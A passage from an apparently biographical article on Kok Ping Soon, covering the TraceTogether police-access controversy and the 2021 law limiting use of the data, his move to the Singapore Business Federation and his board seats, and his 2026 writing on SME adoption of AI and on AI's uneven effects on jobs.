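MDDI says that digital tools cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. The figure covers all the tools together, so it does not show how much TraceTogether contributed. In GovTech's survey from November 2020 to January 2021, 84.5% of citizens were very or extremely satisfied with the government's COVID-19 tools (5 or 6 out of 6). GovTech used the same scale for its general satisfaction scores, which makes its "5 and above" results easier to compare with the Blueprint's targets.

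### The dispute over police access

During 2020 the government said it would use TraceTogether data only against COVID-19. Smart Nation Singapore put this in a heading of its factsheet on the tools, and Balakrishnan gave the same assurance in June. These assurances were wrong, because section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and it had no exception for contact-tracing data.

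The public learned this on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan (2021), a Minister of State for Home Affairs, answered a question from the MP Christopher de Souza in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*. The next day Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the Code when he gave his assurance. He argued that the same power covered bank and phone records, and that the police might need the data after a murder or a terrorist attack. K Shanmugam, the Minister for Law and Home Affairs, said the police would use the data for "very serious offences", as Malay Mail (2021) reported. On 8 January, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised a law.

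Balakrishnan gave a fuller account in February. In late October 2020 a member of the public had asked him whether the police could use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the police could, and that they had already asked for it once. He then discussed with Cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. De Souza submitted his question in early December, about a month after this review began.

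So the minister in charge knew the assurance was false for about two months before the government corrected it. In that time, take-up passed 70%. Singh said that some Singaporeans suspected the government of withholding the information until it reached its target. There is no direct evidence of that motive, and an internal review could explain some of the delay. But people were entitled to know the terms while the government was pressing them to join.

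Sylvia Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, asked why nobody else in government had corrected the ministers. Like Singh, she belonged to the opposition Workers' Party. Singh said some members of the public believed that officials at GovTech and two ministries must have known about the privacy issues, but he named no official. Balakrishnan said that police use had not occurred to him or his engineers. Kok was in charge of GovTech at the time, but there is no evidence of whether he knew about the police power, and he is not known to have commented on it publicly.

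The critics also doubted that the police needed the data. Lim noted that the records would have gaps, because people turned off Bluetooth or left their tokens at home, and that Australia had kept its contact-tracing data from the police. Singh pointed to security cameras, phone forensics and witnesses, and argued that police convenience did not justify risking public trust during a pandemic.

Ministers answered with hypothetical cases, such as the parents of a kidnapped child finding the child's token and begging the police to unlock it. That is a decent argument against a total ban, but the only real case gave it weaker support. Desmond Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told Parliament that the police had requested the data once, over a murder in May 2020, and found nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

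### The 2021 law

Parliament passed the promised law on 2 February 2021, a day after the government introduced it. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies could use personal data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry only for contact tracing. The police could also use it, but only for seven categories of serious offence:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
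- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing a life-threatening injury
- drug offences punishable by death
- escape from custody, where the person is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping, abduction or hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

The restrictions overrode other laws and applied to data the government had already collected. People could refuse an order that broke the restrictions. An official who misused the data faced up to S$20,000 in fines, two years in prison, or both. Ministers could not extend the list of offences without going back to Parliament. Tan added that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request, but the bill included neither safeguard.

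Lim thought the categories were too loose. For example, the words "such as" in the last one left it unclear which sexual assaults counted as serious. Tan replied that this category covered only rape and sexual assault by penetration, which is narrower than the wording of the bill. Lim also asked how defendants could use the data to clear themselves when devices deleted it after 25 days and lawyers often joined a case later than that. Balakrishnan said that people could use their own data in their defence, but this would not help someone whose device had already deleted the records.

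The Workers' Party supported the bill because it gave people more protection than section 20 alone. The Progress Singapore Party opposed it, and its member Leong Mun Wai urged the government to "keep to its original promise" (Fan, 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*).

Balakrishnan told Parliament that 350 people had asked the government to delete their data in the month after the disclosure, while 390,000 had joined. These figures show that there was no mass withdrawal, but they are weaker evidence of trust, since the government had already said that people would need TraceTogether to enter many places. Chan sees the episode as a sign that Singapore was legally unprepared, because it could have limited police use of the data before the dispute.

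People checked in at almost every public venue until restrictions eased on 26 April 2022, according to the Public Service Division's *Do It With Tech*. Chan gives the same date for the phasing out of TraceTogether. Under the 2021 law, the minister responsible for digital government could formally end a system by deciding that Singapore no longer needed it against COVID-19. The agency running it then had to stop collecting personal data and delete what it held as soon as practicable.

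## The Singapore Business Federation and his views on AI, since 2023

Kok spent April and May 2023 preparing for the SBF while still running GovTech, and became the SBF's chief executive officer on 1 June. The federation welcomed Kok, then 52, in a notice of 14 April, *SBF welcomes our new CEO* (2023). GovTech did not mention a resignation or retirement from the civil service in its statement on the change, but the SBF is a business chamber rather than a ministry or statutory board, and none of his later biographies lists a government job after GovTech.

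People Matters reported that Lim Ming Yan, the SBF's chairman at the time, said Kok's experience "across the economic, security, manpower and technology sectors" would help companies prepare for the future. Kok's only known job in a company was his early one at Standard Chartered, so the federation was mainly hiring someone who knew how the government worked.

### What the federation does

The SBF represents more than 32,000 companies, as well as the main local and foreign business chambers, according to ICC Academy. It also sells or arranges services, which in the spring of 2023 included free consulting sessions on digital tools, a one-day course on machine learning for marketing, and help with expanding into Southeast Asia. In its last annual survey before Kok arrived, 931 businesses responded, and their main worries for 2023 were manpower and rising costs.

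At GovTech, Kok could decide what his engineers built, but at the SBF he has to persuade ministers to change policies and companies to change their habits. A Permanent Secretary chaired GovTech, while the SBF elects its chairman at its annual general meeting. In June 2026 it elected Mark Lee, the CEO of Sing Lun Industrial, for the term to 2028 (Chloe Lim, 2026, *CEO of Sing Lun Industrial Mark Lee elected as SBF chairman*). Lee wants the SBF to be a "business-building institution" as well as a representative body, and to make it easier for companies to get help with financing, technology and overseas growth (Low, 2026, *‘Come to us first’, new SBF chairman Mark Lee tells businesses seeking*). Kok was still chief executive under Lee when he published an article in The Business Times on 26 August 2026.

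Even so, the federation works closely with the government. It hosted a conference with the Institute of Policy Studies at which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took questions on AI and jobs, according to MyCareersFuture. It is also working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the statutory board for the digital and media industries, to introduce awards for SMEs' use of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore launches new AI, cybersecurity and quantum-readiness programmes* (2026).

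### Board seats since 2023

When Kok left GovTech, he sat on the boards of IMDA, the Defence Science and Technology Agency, the Institute of Systems Science, and Integrated Health Information Systems, which ran technology for public healthcare. He was also on the council of the National Institute of Education. By March 2025 only the Institute of Systems Science was still in his official biography, so he had probably given up the others. His newer seats mostly concern business and the law:

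| Body | Start | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), the company regulator | 1 June 2023 | 2025 |
| Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) | 1 April 2025 | 1 April 2026 |
| Singapore Pools, the state-owned lottery operator | By March 2025 | 2025 |
| National Integration Council | By March 2025 | 2025 |
| Global Compact Network Singapore | By March 2025 | 2025 |

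Kok joined the board of the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA) on the day he took over the SBF, according to ACRA (2023). The seat may come with the job, because the Ministry of Finance's *Board of Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority* (2022) lists an earlier SBF chief executive, Lam Yi Young. The minister reappointed Kok from 1 April 2024, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Appointments to the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority Board* (2024), and ACRA's *Board of the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority* (2025) still lists him as a member.

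The IPOS appointment is for two years, so it should run until the end of March 2027. The Ministry of Law's *2025 Board Changes at the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore* (2025) lists it along with most of his other seats, including the boards of three bodies linked to the SBF (SBF Holdings, SBF Connect and the SBF Foundation) and membership of Singapore's international arbitration and mediation centres. Only the IPOS seat has a dated record from 2026, in the Ministry of Law's *Board Reappointments at the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore* (2026).

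### Why small companies stop using AI

In February 2026 Kok and Marcus Lam, the executive chairman of the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, wrote *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore* for CNA, a Singapore news outlet. They started from IMDA figures showing that only 14.5% of SMEs had adopted AI in 2024, compared with 62.5% of larger businesses.

Kok and Lam thought that companies of every size face similar problems with AI and that small ones were no less ready for it. In their view, a large company can pay for a long trial and hire a technical lead, while an SME often depends on one enthusiast with several other duties, and the project stalls when daily work gets busy. They did not mention that SME adoption had more than tripled in a year, from 4.2%, which makes the 2024 figure look less like a failure.

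Kok and Lam were more concerned with what happens after a company starts using AI. Many SME employees already use ordinary AI tools to write emails or analyse spreadsheets, but they do it informally and outside the company's systems, so the company loses the productivity gains when they leave. Kok and Lam wanted companies to build AI into functions such as invoicing, procurement and customer service, with tools set up for particular roles.

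One of their examples is Mr Tan, the finance director of a shipping agency with about 50 staff that moves goods door to door between Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam. Interest in Batam's free trade zone has brought the company more business, and therefore more invoices, bank statements and customer messages to process by hand. Mr Tan knows that AI could do some of this and save him time, but he is too busy to find and test the tools and redesign the company's procedures around them. He considered a government grant, the Enterprise Development Grant, but found the application and claims process tedious. The company applied for another grant and was rejected, and an appeal would mean more paperwork.

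Their other example, a tanker operator with about 30 staff, did try AI. The AI's running costs, such as licences and usage charges, soon exceeded the benefits the owner could see. The staff also weren't confident using the tools for daily work, and the company went back to manual processes.

Kok and Lam made four main proposals:

- an AI "booster" on top of the existing Productivity Solutions Grant, to reduce upfront costs
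- tested tools and industry roadmaps from trade associations, chambers and technology companies
- training built around the tasks that each employee does
- flexible training credits that companies can draw on as needs come up, instead of paying for one large programme

They also wanted more industries to copy a programme at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, in which regulators, companies and technology partners share examples and resources. They suggested logistics and wholesale trade, advanced manufacturing and marine services, because companies in those supply chains depend heavily on one another.

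The training proposals fit the two examples better than the grant does. Mr Tan struggled with the forms, which a larger grant would not shorten, and the tanker operator gave up because of running costs rather than upfront ones. Both authors also had an interest in the proposals, since PwC sells advice and the SBF is one of the chambers that would provide guidance. Still, companies in the SBF's 2025 survey named a lack of in-house expertise and uncertainty about where to begin among their main obstacles, so the demand for advice seems real.

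### Adoption and government support since then

AI adoption has risen since 2024, but the gap between SMEs and large local companies has barely narrowed, from 48 percentage points to 47. In 2025, 23.4% of SMEs and 70.4% of large local companies used AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). Adoption is growing much faster among SMEs in relative terms, though, because they started from a low base.

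According to the same IMDA report, 86% of workers used AI at work in 2026. The figure covers a different year and includes staff at large companies, but it fits Kok and Lam's view that many employees use AI where their employer has no system for it. Sopri (2026), in *Adoption is not capability*, made a similar point in August, writing that in many companies the whole capability depends on one person. He was discussing higher adoption figures from a study of 1,500 companies, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had commissioned. Three-quarters of the financial services SMEs in that study said they used AI. Finance is an unusually digital industry, but the gap between that figure and IMDA's 23.4% suggests that the result also depends on what a survey counts as "using AI".

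The article came out just before Budget 2026, probably too late to influence it. Khanna (2026), in *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers*, summarised the government's AI plans as tax incentives, training programmes and coordinated national missions. These are broadly in line with what Kok and Lam wanted, though tax incentives are a different tool from their grant booster. Teo said in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SCS Tech3 Forum* that the missions will first focus on four sectors that produce over 40% of Singapore's GDP, which resembles their call for industry-specific help.

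In May 2026 the government announced further support for SMEs through a guide to adopting AI and new partnerships with industry. In *Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the ATxEnterprise 2026 Opening Ceremony*, Tan Kiat How (2026) said that more than 26,000 SMEs had benefited from the government's Digital Enterprise Blueprint, which aims to reach 50,000 in five years. In *IMDA expands digital support for SMEs*, Chakraborty (2026) reported that IMDA added help with data and AI through technology companies in October. The 26,000 figure covers all companies that received help, so it does not show how many were still using the tools a year later, which was Kok and Lam's main concern.

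### AI and jobs

Kok turned from companies to workers in August 2026, in *AI will affect jobs unevenly. Singapore’s response must be just as targeted*. He wrote that Singapore needs AI to stay competitive, but that its effect on workers "cannot be left entirely to the market". Job losses can come early, while new jobs may appear only after companies have reorganised their work.

His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of AI. "Cognitive AI" is software that writes, codes, researches and analyses data, and it affects office work first. "Embodied AI" controls robots, vehicles and machines in factories, ports, warehouses and construction sites.

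Kok's main worry about cognitive AI is its effect on junior staff. Singapore will still need lawyers, accountants and programmers, but AI can increasingly do the research, basic coding and financial analysis through which beginners learn and develop judgement. A company might therefore save money at first by keeping its senior professionals and hiring fewer juniors, but this would weaken the career ladder "at the bottom".

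Kok supported this with figures on new graduates. The share who found full-time permanent work within six months fell from 87.5% in 2022 to 74.4% in 2025, and the share with no job offers rose from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.5% in 2025. He acknowledged that AI was not the only reason and that he was describing a correlation.

Research by the Institute for Adult Learning supports that caution. According to its analysis, graduates were already moving into management more slowly by around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Graduates who started work after that increasingly took technical and clerical jobs that had not previously required a degree, and by 2019 workers in those jobs typically earned slightly less than the national median. The institute concluded that AI did not cause this problem but is making it worse. If so, protecting junior jobs from AI would solve only part of it.

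Kok was much more optimistic about robots. Many physical industries in Singapore have too few workers, and he thought that without automation some operations would rely more on foreign labour, move abroad or close. He pointed to China's highly automated factories as the competition. He also expected new local jobs in maintaining robots, training them and managing fleets of autonomous vehicles.

His most specific proposal was that the government raise the foreign worker levy, which employers pay for each foreign worker, for jobs that robots can already do. The increase was meant to make buying a robot more attractive than hiring cheaper labour from abroad. Kok proposed this even though it would cost some of the SBF's own members money. Deciding when a robot is a practical alternative would be difficult, because a small company might face the higher levy before it could afford one. As a partial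 answer, Kok suggested that trade associations and large companies buy shared systems and pass on what they learn to SMEs.

He wanted apprenticeships, supervised projects and redesigned junior roles for young workers, and retraining linked to actual vacancies for people in mid-career. He also argued that companies should share the gains from AI through better pay, career progression or working conditions, but he did not propose a way to make them do it.

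Kok relied heavily on an August 2026 study by the Ministry of Trade and Industry. According to Kok, early adopters of AI had higher revenue and more employees, and the gains in local employment went mainly to higher earners and mid-career workers at first, then spread more widely as companies developed their AI capabilities. He concluded that the benefits "will spread" if companies also redesign jobs and train staff. This is plausible but goes further than the findings he described. Companies that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt AI, and the wider gains could have had causes other than training.

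### Where others differ

Kok's position is close to the government's. In his May Day speech, Wong promised that the government would look after every worker, even if it could not save every job. The Straits Times' *Can Singapore's protect every worker doctrine take on AI* (2026) interprets this as a choice to allow the adoption of AI and to help workers rather than protect their current jobs. Kok likewise wrote that avoiding "jobless growth" does not mean preventing every job loss.

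That phrase came from the unions. Ng Chee Meng, an MP who leads the National Trades Union Congress, brought a motion on it to Parliament on 5 May. In *Motion on ‘An Artificial Intelligence Transition with No Jobless Growth’* (2026), he spoke for new graduates and mid-career professionals, as Kok later did, but also for blue-collar workers worried about finding good jobs. Kok called the debate "timely". He differs from Ng mainly in emphasis, treating automation in blue-collar industries chiefly as a solution to labour shortages.

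He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, was more doubtful that growth from AI would create good jobs for vulnerable groups. In her speech on the same motion, *An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition with No Jobless Growth*, she warned that these groups are more likely to hold low-paid, routine jobs and may face a greater risk of losing them to automation. She asked for research on Singapore with public data. Her concern is a serious problem for Kok's case on robots, because a shortage of workers across an industry does not guarantee that a particular cleaner or warehouse worker will find another job at the same pay, and the new jobs Kok listed would require different skills.

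Khanna proposed wage insurance, which typically pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. Kok's four recommendations include nothing similar. They would help people find work but would not replace the income they lose in the meantime.

The most serious harm Kok considered in his two articles was wider inequality. He quoted Elon Musk's description of AI as a "supersonic tsunami", but only when discussing jobs. Neither article discusses AI safety, the regulation of AI systems, or severe risks such as people losing control of advanced AI.

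### Foreign workers and trade

Kok has argued for openness to foreign workers and trade, according to the summaries in The Business Times' list of his articles. In July 2026 he wrote that without foreign workers and global talent, Singapore's growth would slow and its position as a business hub would come under pressure. He also wanted a strong "local core" in the workforce. His levy proposal a month later is compatible with this, since it would discourage foreign hiring only where robots could do the work. In April 2025 he warned that Singapore's value as an open trading hub would be under threat if powerful countries acted alone instead of following shared rules. In March 2026 he wrote about the World Trade Organization's 1998 agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and called that month's ministerial conference a "tipping point" for Singapore's digital economy.
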